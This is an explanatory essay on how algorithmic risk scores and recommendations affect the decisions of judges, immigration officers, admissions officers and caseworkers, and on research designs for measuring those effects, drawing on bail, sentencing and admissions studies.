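# Algorithmic recommendations and professional discretion: measuring their effect on institutional decisions

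## Algorithmic recommendations and professional discretion: the basic ideas

An algorithmic recommendation is an action that a statistical or AI system proposes to someone who must decide a case. Courts use such systems to help decide on bail, hospitals on treatment, and lenders on loans. Here, the tool is the system, and the professional is the judge, doctor or loan officer who makes the final decision. Discretion is the professional's authority to choose among the permitted decisions by their own judgment, and an override is a decision that differs from the recommendation. The word "AI" can mislead in this field. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find that most risk tools used there rely on older statistical methods that add up points for a few recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. Most field evidence therefore concerns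 such point scores, and very little concerns language models.

A bail hearing in New Jersey in June 2017 involved both an algorithmic recommendation and a judge's discretion. Prosecutors had charged Hassan Travis with first-degree robbery after a man in Newark reported that two robbers had taken $25 from him and that he had been shot at. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's opinion in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), the judge had the results of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a point score based on nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record. Travis scored 1 out of 6, the lowest possible, both for the risk of missing court and for the risk of a new crime, but the accompanying recommendation was against release. The judge detained him and gave six reasons, including the violence of the offence, the forensic evidence, his motive to flee and the recommendation itself.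 The judge did not have to detain him. The defence had stressed that Travis had no record, had a job and had turned himself in, and New Jersey judges may depart from a recommendation as long as they explain why.

### From a prediction to a recommendation

The lowest risk score came with advice to detain because the advice depends on more than the score. A prediction is the tool's estimate of how likely an outcome is, and a recommendation is the action chosen by applying a rule to that estimate. New Jersey's rule is a chart called the Decision Making Framework, which combines the scores with the current charge. For certain charges, including first-degree robbery, the recommendation is against release regardless of the scores.

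Officials choose the charges on that list, and other officials lobby them about it. In a letter on the bail reform, the New Jersey Attorney General asked that certain gun charges trigger either a flag for violence or an automatic recommendation against release. When New Jersey Courts announced changes to the recommendations, their examples of charges that already led to a recommendation to detain included no weapons offences. By the time of the Supreme Court's opinion, the list included seven weapons offences, so a defendant with the same scores could get opposite recommendations before and after the change.

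A simpler rule is a cut-off. Suppose a tool puts a defendant's chance of absconding or reoffending at 25%. The same estimate produces the recommendation "detain" with a cut-off of 20% and "release" with a cut-off of 30%. The choice of cut-off depends on how bad we judge two harms to be. Let D be the harm of jailing this person until trial and M the harm if he is released and absconds or reoffends. Release then carries an expected harm of 0.25 × M, so detention is the lesser harm only if D is smaller than that. More generally, detention is the lesser harm when the risk exceeds D/M. Someone who thinks M is five times as bad as D would therefore set the cut-off at 20% and detain him, while someone who thinks it is three times as bad would set it at 33% and release him. (This leaves out a good deal, such as supervised release, which lies between the two.) Researchers can measure how often detention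 causes people to lose their jobs, but deciding how many lost jobs are as bad as one robbery requires a value judgment, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical.

Kentucky's legislature made such a choice in 2011. From June of that year, the law recommended release without money bail for every defendant who scored below 14 on the state's risk checklist. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist, which had twelve questions worth up to 24 points in total. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points; a prior misdemeanour conviction, a past failure to appear and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 each. A defendant with all four had 13 points and counted as "moderate" risk. Lacking a verified means of support added 1 more point, which raised the defendant to "high" risk.

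Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compares that cut-off with judges' earlier decisions. About 90% of cases fell below it, but judges had previously set no money bail in only 32%. With the same scores, a cut-off of 4 points would have matched their existing practice, and a cut-off of 2 would have pushed them towards demanding money more often.

### Four arrangements

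Albright sorts the ways of combining a tool with a professional into four, in order of how much they rely on the tool:

1. No tool: the professional decides alone.
2. Prediction only: the professional sees a score or a risk level, with no advice on what to do about it.
3. Prediction with recommendation: the professional sees both and may override.
4. A binding rule: the tool's output determines the decision.

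Kentucky has tried every arrangement that involves a tool. Before June 2011, a court officer who telephoned a judge about a new arrest could choose whether to mention the defendant's risk level. After that date the officer had to mention it, and the recommendation came with it. Kentucky Courts' *Pretrial Release Decisions and Outcomes* describes a procedure close to a binding rule, called "administrative release", in its edition on cases from 2017 to 2021. Low- and moderate-risk defendants go free without a bond hearing unless their charge or record excludes them. In 2015 individual judges could choose whether to use the procedure, and in January 2017 it became mandatory statewide.

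A binding rule takes away the judge's discretion in individual cases, but whoever writes the rule still has plenty. Kentucky Courts' *Pretrial Release Decisions and Outcomes* for the first half of 2025 lists two orders that narrowed eligibility. A January order removed defendants with a Class D felony charge and moderate scores on both risks, and a June order removed those still eligible with a Class D felony drug charge.

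Researchers who report "the effect of the algorithm" may be comparing different pairs of these arrangements. Comparing no tool with a binding rule tests whether the tool would decide better than the professional. Albright cites the best-known result of this type, from Kleinberg and colleagues, who simulated a policy in which a predictive algorithm made bail decisions without a judge. They estimated that this policy could cut jail populations by 42% with no change in crime.

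Comparing no tool with a tool that the professional may override is closer to the choice institutions actually face. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly selected the hearings at which a judge would receive the PSA scores and a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) presents this as the first field experiment of its kind. Because the judge received the scores and recommendation together, the trial cannot separate their effects. Albright's Kentucky study can isolate the effect of the recommendation, because the recommendation was new while the scores stayed the same. The recommendation raised release without money bail by 30–40% among cases near the cut-off.

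Some studies compare the judge alone, the judge with a tool, and the tool alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison with the Dane County data, and considers both the PSA and a large language model deciding alone. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah.

### Why institutions grant discretion, and why they limit it

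The usual argument for leaving the decision to a person is that the person can see facts that may matter but are missing from the tool's data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. Such facts are the professional's private information. But a judge also gets tired, and notices things that predict little or nothing, such as a defendant's demeanour. An outsider who sees only that the judge departed from the recommendation cannot tell whether the reason was private information, tiredness or an uninformative detail.

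An override can correct one mistake in a recommendation and introduce others. Jonathan Mercedes, whose appeal the New Jersey Supreme Court heard together with Travis's, faced charges over a shooting and, separately, over 349 bags of heroin. Both recommendations were against release, but the judge released him under monitoring. The risk score in the drug case was high partly because it counted the shooting as a "pending charge". The judge thought the shooting should not count, and the Supreme Court agreed. But it also found that the judge should not have treated two drug convictions as one without knowing more, that he seemed to have given little weight to nine failures to appear, and that he had wrongly discounted the evidence because he doubted an informant. It sent the case back.

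Institutions also grant discretion because they have several aims. A bail judge weighs public safety and attendance at court against the harm of jailing someone who may be innocent, and a sentencing judge may also consider deterrence and retribution. A risk score covers only some of these considerations. In *The Economics of Professional Decision-Making*, MacLeod (2025) models doctors and judges who cannot attach firm probabilities to outcomes, and concludes that human values are then essential to making the best choice.

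A judge is also accountable to the defendant in ways that a points table by itself is not. The defendant can argue with the judge, who must answer with reasons, and a higher court can review those reasons, as it did for Travis and Mercedes.

The case for limiting discretion starts with how differently professionals use it. The Marshall Project's *Kentucky’s Protracted Struggle to Get Rid of Bail* (2015) describes Donald Hayes, a 67-year-old with no record who shot a man dead after a road-rage incident and claimed self-defence. The risk-assessment tool rated him low risk. One judge set bail at $10,000. After a public outcry, another raised it to $50,000, although the defendant, charge and score had not changed. The second judge remarked that a risk assessment "can never substitute for judicial discretion". The first later said that he should have required no money.

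*Justice on a Budget* reports a similar contrast between whole counties: in 2018, 17% of defendants in Boyd County, Kentucky, were released without financial conditions, against 65% in neighbouring Lawrence County. Differences in the counties' cases may explain some of that gap, but 48 percentage points seems too large for them to explain all of it. The gap therefore raises doubts about consistency between professionals, meaning how often different professionals would decide the same case the same way.

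Bias is another reason for limits. Prejudice about race or class is the familiar worry, and a tool built on past records can carry it too. McKay describes a less obvious bias that comes from the job. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake; if a judge jails someone who would have behaved perfectly well, nobody ever finds out. This lopsidedness may push judges towards harshness. (It also leaves researchers with selective labels, since the decision itself determines which outcomes they ever observe.)

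Researchers have compared the accuracy of experts and formulas since at least the 1920s. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 3,000 Illinois parolees and counted how many of 21 factors were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and the formulas did at least as well in essentially all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies. Of these, 64 favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 were about even, although in most of them the clinicians had extra information. To count as a win, a method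 needed a lead of roughly 60% correct against 50%. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* calls the claim that structured tools beat clinical judgment an oversimplification, and *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* describes a dispute of some 70 years in child welfare, the "risk assessment wars". Still, 8 wins in 136 studies is a poor record for unaided prediction. But these studies compare clinicians with formulas, and don't test what clinicians do when they are given the formula's answer.

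### Who really decides

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, explains why the discretion of front-line officials matters. Teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges have too many cases and too little time, so they develop routines to cope. Those routines become the policy that the public experiences, whatever the statute says. Kentucky's bail calls fit this description. Albright reports that judges decided within a few minutes by telephone, and that after 2011 they could override the recommendation with a couple of words such as "flight risk". Seen this way, the recommendation was the legislature's attempt to regain some control over a policy that judges had been making call by call.

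Whether such an attempt succeeds depends on who has what the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), call real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss who knows little about the options will approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes, so real authority goes to whoever has the information. A judge with three minutes and a risk level could be in the boss's position, routinely approving recommendations while holding only the formal right to refuse. Real authority would then lie with the people who chose the cut-off. Another judge under the same statute might ignore every recommendation and keep both kinds of authority.

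The wording of a rule can affect how much weight a recommendation carries. New Jersey's bail rule originally allowed judges to treat a recommendation against release as sufficient evidence for detention. The state's Supreme Court revised the rule in a 2018 opinion, so that a recommendation based only on the charge cannot justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence. Judges made the final decision under both versions.

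### Three questions

An institution that has given its professionals a tool needs to find out whether the tool's recommendations change decisions, whether they make decisions more alike, and whether they improve decision quality. Decision quality is how well decisions serve the institution's stated aim, judged by something other than agreement with the tool.

If the recommendations change no decisions, they have made decisions neither more alike nor better. This is the only safe inference from the answer to one of these questions to the answers to the others. But a steady release rate does not prove that no decisions changed, because a judge may release ten people he would have jailed and jail ten he would have released.

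A recommendation can change decisions without improving them. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0), but the rate of misclassified defendants did not change.

A recommendation can change decisions without making them more alike. Suppose two judges have similar caseloads, and one releases 60% of defendants while the other releases 30%. A new recommendation favours release. The lenient judge follows it and starts releasing 80%, while the strict judge ignores it. The average release rate rises from 45% to 55%, but the gap between the judges grows from 30 percentage points to 50. If both judges had instead followed a rule to jail everyone accused of robbery, they would agree on all those cases, but their agreement would not establish whether jailing all of those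 defendants served any aim of the court.

Knowing how accurate a tool is does not answer these questions either. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, a tool may predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions when they receive its predictions as advice, and very accurate recommendations have little effect on judges who routinely disregard them.

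## Measuring how far a recommendation changes decisions

Suppose an employment office wants to know how much a new tool influences its caseworkers. The tool recommends for or against a training course, and caseworkers' decisions match the recommendation in 76% of cases. This agreement rate overstates the tool's influence, because caseworkers use many of the same facts as the tool and would often reach the same answer without it. To find out how often, the office can run the tool on some cases without showing caseworkers the recommendations. If decisions match these hidden recommendations 70% of the time, the effect of showing the recommendation is only 6 percentage points.

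The same result can be expressed as a share of the disagreements. Caseworkers and the tool disagreed in 30 cases out of 100 when the recommendation was hidden. Displaying it reduced this to 24, a fall of one fifth. If A₀ is the agreement rate with the recommendation hidden and A₁ the rate with it displayed, the effect is A₁ − A₀ and the share of disagreements removed is (A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀). This share helps when comparing offices that start from different agreement rates. A rise from 90% to 96% is also 6 points, but it removes three fifths of the disagreements.

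Both numbers are net changes. Showing the recommendation may have brought ten decisions in every 100 into line with it and moved four others away from it, so at least 6 in 100 decisions changed.

Professionals' decisions can match a tool's recommendations often even when the two are unrelated. A high agreement rate is therefore not enough to show that professionals defer to the tool, though people often read it that way. If officers detain 90% of people and a tool recommends detention for a random 90%, the two will match in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In the Wisconsin bail trial, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, decisions matched the displayed recommendation 70% of the time, but displaying it had raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points.

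### Randomising whether professionals see the tool

The most direct way to measure the effect is to choose at random which cases display a recommendation, as the employment office did. The tool has to process every case, including those where its output is hidden, because otherwise there is no A₀ to subtract. Random selection makes the two groups of cases alike on average, so a difference in decisions larger than chance would produce must come from the display.

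Such a trial needs more cases than people often expect. The office would need about 860 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 76% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise half that size would take roughly four times as many.

Leakage can also bias the trial. A caseworker who sees the recommendation in half her cases may learn what the tool tends to favour and start applying it to the other half. Her decisions in those cases then move closer to the tool's recommendations, and the trial understates the effect. The office can avoid this by randomising caseworkers rather than cases, but it probably has 40 caseworkers, not 1,700, so the estimate becomes much less precise.

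Randomising whether decision-makers see the tool's output measures the effect of having that output at all, but not how much their decisions depend on the particular score. A decision might have been different if the tool had rated the same person a 7 instead of a 5. This matters because a score depends partly on choices that have little to do with the person, such as which years of data the developers used.

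### Randomising which score they see

An institution could measure how far scores change decisions by inflating some people's scores and deflating others', but it would be knowingly harming the second group. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found a way to avoid this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about many individuals. If the institution randomly chooses which model's score the professional sees, some people get the higher of their two scores and others the lower, but nobody gets a score from a model known to be worse.

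They tried this at a highly selective US university in the 2022 admissions round, with 19,545 applications. Both models predicted whether the university would admit an applicant, using gradient-boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. The inputs included grades, essays, activities and demographic details, but no SAT or ACT scores. Model 1 was trained on applicants from the 2020–21 round, and Model 2 on applicants from both 2019–20 and 2020–21. In a validation test on 2020–21 applicants, Model 1 ranked a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 86.9% of the time, and Model 2 did so 87.8% of the time.

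Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10, showing which tenth of the range the applicant's predicted chance fell into. The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and disagreed most in the middle of the range. Officers did not know which model had produced the score in front of them. The comparison uses the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed. (The 95% intervals below follow from the standard errors that Lee and colleagues report.)

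| Applicants | Number | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1's score was higher | 7,166 | 4.2% | 4.5% | +0.29 (−0.65 to +1.23) |
| Model 2's score was higher | 7,139 | 3.7% | 4.3% | +0.56 (−0.34 to +1.46) |
| All | 14,305 | 4.0% | 4.4% | +0.42 (−0.23 to +1.07) |

The overall difference is small and could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects much above one percentage point, and therefore rule out substantial sensitivity to the score. The data do rule out effects that large, but whether a smaller effect is substantial depends on the base admission rate, which is only 4.0%. A gain of 1.07 points, which the data allow, would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter, and I suspect most applicants would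 call that substantial.

Showing a score did not make a bigger difference when the gap between the two models' scores was bigger, as it should have if officers were relying on the score. Showing Model 1's score when it was three steps higher went with a 3.7-point lower admission rate, but showing Model 2's when it was four steps higher went with a 3.7-point higher rate. When Model 2's score was five steps higher, showing it went with a lower rate, though that estimate is based on about six admissions in one group and none in the other. The pattern looks like noise. Lee and colleagues also checked applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had a much better chance of admission, and found an average difference of −0.5 points.

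The experiment also shows that a correlation between scores and decisions can greatly overstate reliance on a tool. In both groups, admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores influenced the decisions. But the models had learned to predict this university's admissions, so the rates would have risen in the same way if the officers had never looked at the scores. The randomised comparison found almost no reliance on the tool.

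The result has two possible explanations, and the design can't distinguish between them. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have given it a fair amount of weight but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same, in which case a much larger change in the score could still change their decisions. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of having a score compared with having none, since every officer saw a score for every applicant.

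The university gave officers a predictive score without a recommended decision. It described the score as a rough guide to where they should focus their attention, and set no cut-off. A tool that displays "deny" may have quite a different effect.

### Comparing decisions before and after a change

Institutions often change their tools without running a trial, but a sudden change can substitute for one. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) studies such a change at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers use a risk-assessment tool when deciding whether to detain or release noncitizens. The tool used to recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed release as an option the tool could recommend. The share of decisions that ended in release, including release on bond, fell from around 10% to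 around 5%.

Hausman's method compares decisions just before the date with decisions just after it, so slow trends, such as a gradual change in whom ICE arrests, have little time to matter. However, the comparison includes the effects of anything else that changed that day, and several things did. ICE also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so that it now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. The flight-risk scores changed as well, and Hausman says he cannot separate their influence from that of the recommendations. The halving is therefore the effect of the whole software update, and it is unknown how much of it came from the missing release recommendation.

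Even so, the effect is large, and agreement rates would not have predicted it. Before the change, officers overrode release recommendations well over half the time. People with these recommendations still had a better chance of release than those recommended for detention, because officers virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain. Anyone monitoring only the override rate for release recommendations would have missed this difference and concluded that officers paid the recommendations little attention and that removing them would change little.

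The near-total agreement on detention does not by itself show deference, since officers might have wanted to detain all those people anyway. After the change in June 2017, people who would earlier have had a release recommendation had a recommendation to detain or a referral instead, yet officers became only slightly more willing to override the tool. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against its advice. This pattern looks much more like deference than the admissions result does. ICE officers answer to those supervisors, whereas a criminal judge is independent, so the pattern is weak evidence of how a court would respond.

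A before-and-after comparison can also mislead about how long an effect lasts. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) studies a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment for bail decisions from one day to the next. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5% and release on non-financial bond rose by 6.5%, but neither change lasted beyond two months, so an evaluation that stopped after six weeks would have missed that the effects were temporary.

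### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

A third kind of comparison is possible when a recommendation depends on a cut-off score. Someone who scores one point below the cut-off is usually very similar to someone who scores one point above it, but only one of them gets the recommendation. A jump in decisions at the cut-off therefore measures the recommendation's effect.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, use this method on felony sentencing in Virginia. In July 2002 the state introduced a point score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences whom its guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison. The score covered age, employment, marital status and criminal record, among other things. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 for having been locked up five or more times as an adult. The state wanted to divert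 the lowest-risk quarter of these offenders from jail to probation, or from prison to probation or a short jail term. If someone scored below the cut-off, the judge's cover sheet had a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges had to look further back in the worksheets to find the score itself.

Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports a difference in length of 1.75 months, against an average sentence of 10.7 months. The tick in the box did change sentences, but the standard error is 0.81 months, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 3.3 months.

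The method would fail if the officials who filled in the worksheets had adjusted the points to get the answer they wanted, because the people on either side of the cutoff would then differ. Stevenson and Doleac looked for sudden changes in age, race, sex, offence and recent convictions at the cutoff and found none.

The agreement rate is a poor guide here too. Judges followed 44% of the recommendations to divert, but some of those defendants would have avoided prison without a recommendation. The jump at the cut-off is a better estimate of the recommendation's effect, though only for defendants near the cut-off. Defendants with very low scores may have been obvious candidates for probation anyway, so the effect on them could be close to zero.

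A gap at the cut-off does not show whether judges became more lenient towards defendants with a ticked box, harsher towards those with an empty one, or both. The tool assessed defendants on both sides of the cut-off, so an empty box also gives judges information. All three responses could produce the same gap, but they would have different effects on the number of people in prison.

Stevenson and Doleac also compared the change in sentences after the tool arrived for defendants who qualified for an assessment with the change for those who didn't. This removes any trend that affected both groups equally. The tool was designed to keep people out of prison, but they found no detectable effect on incarceration. In the Online Appendix, which covers about 64,600 cases, the estimated effect was a 1.0 percentage point increase in the chance of jail or prison, from a starting level of 79%. The standard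 error was 0.86, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to +2.7 points.

(This estimate is probably a little diluted. Only about 70% of the defendants who seemed to qualify actually received an assessment, partly because the records don't identify everyone who was exempt, and partly because officials seem to have skipped some assessments they should have done.)

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders is an even clearer warning. It could only make the guidelines harsher. A score above the first cut-off raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, and higher scores raised it further. At that first cut-off, higher-scoring defendants were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated and received sentences about 34% longer. But among people convicted of rape, the group that the second comparison could cover, the tool's introduction lowered the chance of incarceration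 by 5 percentage points and shortened sentences by about 24%. The cut-off results alone would have suggested that the tool made sentencing more severe. Judges apparently treated a score below the cut-off as grounds for leniency, although the state had never presented it that way. Stevenson and Doleac had few cases, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the reversal of direction is hard to dismiss.

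### When the average effect is zero

The jump at the cut-off shows that the tool affected some of Virginia's drug, larceny and fraud offenders, even though its average effect was zero. Stevenson and Doleac also looked beyond the cut-off by estimating scores for defendants whom Virginia had sentenced before the tool existed. After Virginia introduced the tool, sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest, while the total length of sentences hardly changed.

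The effect also differed by age, which the statewide average does not show. Compared with older defendants, those under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison once the tool was in use, and their sentences became about 12% longer. If judges had followed every recommendation, the relative increase in the likelihood of jail or prison would have been about 15 points, so their overrides prevented most of it.

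Effects can also cancel out between professionals. If half of the admissions officers rated an applicant higher after seeing a high score, and the other half, who disliked the tool, rated the applicant lower, the average effect would be close to zero even though the score swayed every officer. Lee and colleagues report separate estimates for groups of applicants, none clearly different from zero, but these would not reveal a split between officers. To detect one, a researcher has to estimate the effect for each officer, which takes many cases per officer.

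No design can measure the effect of a recommendation on a single case, because each person is judged only once, with the recommendation or without it. But an evaluator can decide in advance which groups the recommendation might plausibly affect in opposite directions, and make the trial large enough to check them. Choosing the groups afterwards is riskier, because an analyst could find an explanation for whichever results happened to be significant. In the admissions experiment, three of the twelve gap-by-gap estimates were statistically significant, and any of them could have been used this way.

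### How large the effects in courts are

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on criminal courts, most of it published between 2010 and 2025, and concluded that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. Most of the studies come from the United States, and the reviewers acknowledge that their search was selective.

Some of their evidence fits that conclusion well. In one laboratory experiment, people who received algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. The evidence from Virginia also fits, particularly since judges there seemed to use the scores less over time.

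The review cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the use of risk tools was associated with lower incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, but if half of all defendants would otherwise be locked up, an odds ratio of 0.63 lowers that share to about 39%, which is a big change for a court system. The better reason to discount the finding is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The null result that the review stresses most, from the Wisconsin trial, concerns the rate of wrong decisions, not how many decisions changed.

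The review also omits some of the largest estimates. It cites neither Hausman's study, which is outside the review's scope because it covers immigration officers rather than criminal courts, nor Albright's study of Kentucky bail. "Modest" seems a fair summary of the typical effect when a court gives judges a risk score and lets them decide how to use it. But it is a poor prediction of the effect when an agency changes the recommendation itself, especially if its staff are held accountable for departing from it.

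### Drafts from language models

A language model can give a professional a memo or a draft ruling rather than just a score. CalMatters, a California news outlet, reports that the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing such a tool, made by Learned Hand, in February 2026 under a contract worth roughly $314,000. The tool uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write research memos and draft orders. Riverside County's court is also testing it, mostly for memos in civil and probate cases. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it has not published results.

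One Los Angeles judge told CalMatters that courts might use a tentative decision from the tool as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". The worry is reasonable, because a draft comes with arguments and, unlike a risk score, saves the judge the work of writing if accepted. But a judge who finds one invented citation may throw out the whole draft. The studies above don't show whether drafts change decisions more than scores do, because they all concern scores and the recommendations attached to them. Ben-Michael and colleagues' comparison included a language model, but it decided without a judge, so the comparison doesn't show how a draft would affect a judge's decision.

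The Los Angeles pilot could provide A₀, the rate at which judge and tool agree when the judge hasn't seen the tool's draft. A court spokesperson said the testing uses motions that judges have already decided, so the court could compare the drafts with those rulings. To measure A₁, the court would have to show judges the drafts in some live cases, which the contract allows, and withhold them in others chosen at random.

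The court could also borrow the admissions design. When two equally good models reach opposite conclusions on the same motion, the court could toss a coin to decide which draft the judge receives. If judges usually ruled the same way as the draft they received, the court would know that its rulings on these motions depended on the choice of model.

Either trial should measure the effect on the ruling itself. Overlap in wording would exaggerate the effect, because a judge who starts from a draft will keep many of its sentences even if she reverses its conclusion. The court would also have to log which judges saw which drafts, because the current policies in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only when generative AI wrote the whole document. A researcher reviewing the files later could not tell which of the other rulings had begun as a draft.

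## Finding out why professionals follow or depart from a recommendation

A judge who releases more defendants when a tool recommends release may have learned something about their risk, or she may just feel protected by the recommendation or be too busy to disagree. Her decisions look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A more accurate tool should improve her decisions if she is learning from it. But if she follows it because she feels protected, she may follow a bad recommendation just as readily, and training her to interpret scores will do little.

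An institution can separate many of these explanations by asking professionals for their own estimate of the risk, and the decision they would make, before and after they see the tool's output. A recommendation that informs them changes the estimate. If it works through blame, effort or orders, the decision changes and the estimate stays put. (People dislike contradicting what they have just written down, so asking for a first estimate may itself alter the decision. The institution should ask in a random sample of cases and check whether decisions there differ from the rest.)

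### New information

A score can inform a caseworker even if she could look up every fact behind it, because she may not know how much each fact matters. Scores could add a lot in child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025) calculate in *Better Together?* that in California between 2014 and 2019, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that was not investigated.

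If professionals change their decisions because a risk score gives them new information, the score should matter most when it differs from what they would have guessed, and hardly at all when it repeats what they already know. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports results that partly fit this prediction, from a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. In the trial, supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later maltreatment referrals also fell.

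But a supervisor who feared being blamed for ignoring a high score would also have acted mainly on the highest scores, and if the scores were accurate, her extra interventions would have helped children too. To separate the effect of information from the effect of fearing blame, a researcher needs cases in which supervisors already had the prediction when the recommendation was introduced.

### Less blame for the same mistake

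Suppose a judge weighs only two downsides for herself: detaining someone, which she counts as 1, and being blamed if she releases someone who then commits a crime, which she counts as 5. She releases a defendant if his risk of committing a crime times 5 is below 1, so her cut-off is 20%. The legislature then starts recommending release. If something goes wrong, she can point to the recommendation, so the blame falls to 3.5 and her cut-off rises to 1/3.5, or about 29%.

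For a defendant with a 25% risk, the judge's expected blame falls from 1.25 before the recommendation to 0.875 after it. She now releases him, although she thinks he is as dangerous as before. Her decisions about defendants at 10% or 40% do not change, so the size of the effect depends on how many defendants fall between the two cut-offs. The arithmetic is the same as for the D/M cut-off in bail, except that M was the harm of a crime to everyone and here it is the harm to the judge's reputation.

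Albright uses a slightly fuller version of this model for Kentucky, where judges chose whether to demand money bail. Some defendants pay and go home, so demanding bail doesn't always lead to detention. If 60% of defendants asked for bail are detained, the expected cost of demanding it is 0.6 rather than 1, and the same fall in blame moves the cut-off from 12% to about 17%.

### The Kentucky bail study

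Kentucky's 2011 law helps distinguish between the two explanations. If recommendations only convey information about risk, judges' decisions should not have changed, because the new advice against money bail for defendants scoring below 14 points repeated a risk level that judges could already hear. If recommendations reduce the blame judges face, judges should have demanded money less often from low- and moderate-risk defendants and no less often from high-risk ones.

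Albright tests this on about 131,000 first bail decisions made between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013. She excludes the many minor offences for which the same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that would have changed the mix of defendants.

Her first design compares the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Decisions without money bail, which she calls lenient, rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of about 50%. They rose at every risk score from 0 to 13. The increase was 14.8 percentage points from a base of 60% at a score of 0, and 10.1 percentage points from a base of 18% at a score of 13. The two groups had been moving in parallel before the law, but she can observe this for less than three months because the checklist changed in March 2011.

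Her second design looks only at defendants near the cut-off. After the law, those just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision than those just above it. Only part of that gap was due to the recommendation, because defendants just above the cut-off also had a "high risk" label and more of them had a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 6.2 points, or about 40% of the 16% rate of lenient decisions among defendants with exactly 14 points.

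These estimates could still include the effect of new information. The law also made it compulsory to tell judges the risk level, so some of them may have started receiving it at the same time as the recommendation.

Albright estimates how often judges heard the risk label before the law by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Lenient decisions dropped by 7.9 points at that boundary before the law and by 9.9 points after it. If judges who heard the label reacted to it equally in both periods, they must have heard it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9). The 6.2 points at the 14-point cut-off therefore include the effect of the recommendation plus a fifth of the effect of the label. The label's effect there can be at most 8.1 points (6.5/0.8), so the recommendation accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points.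 From this range, she concludes that recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. In her March 2024 draft, the figure was 50%.

The lower end of that range is uncertain because it depends on the 80% being exact. The gap before the law is an imprecise estimate based on a few months of data. If judges had been hearing the risk level in only half of cases, the same calculation would allow a label effect of up to 13 points, and the recommendation's effect could be zero.

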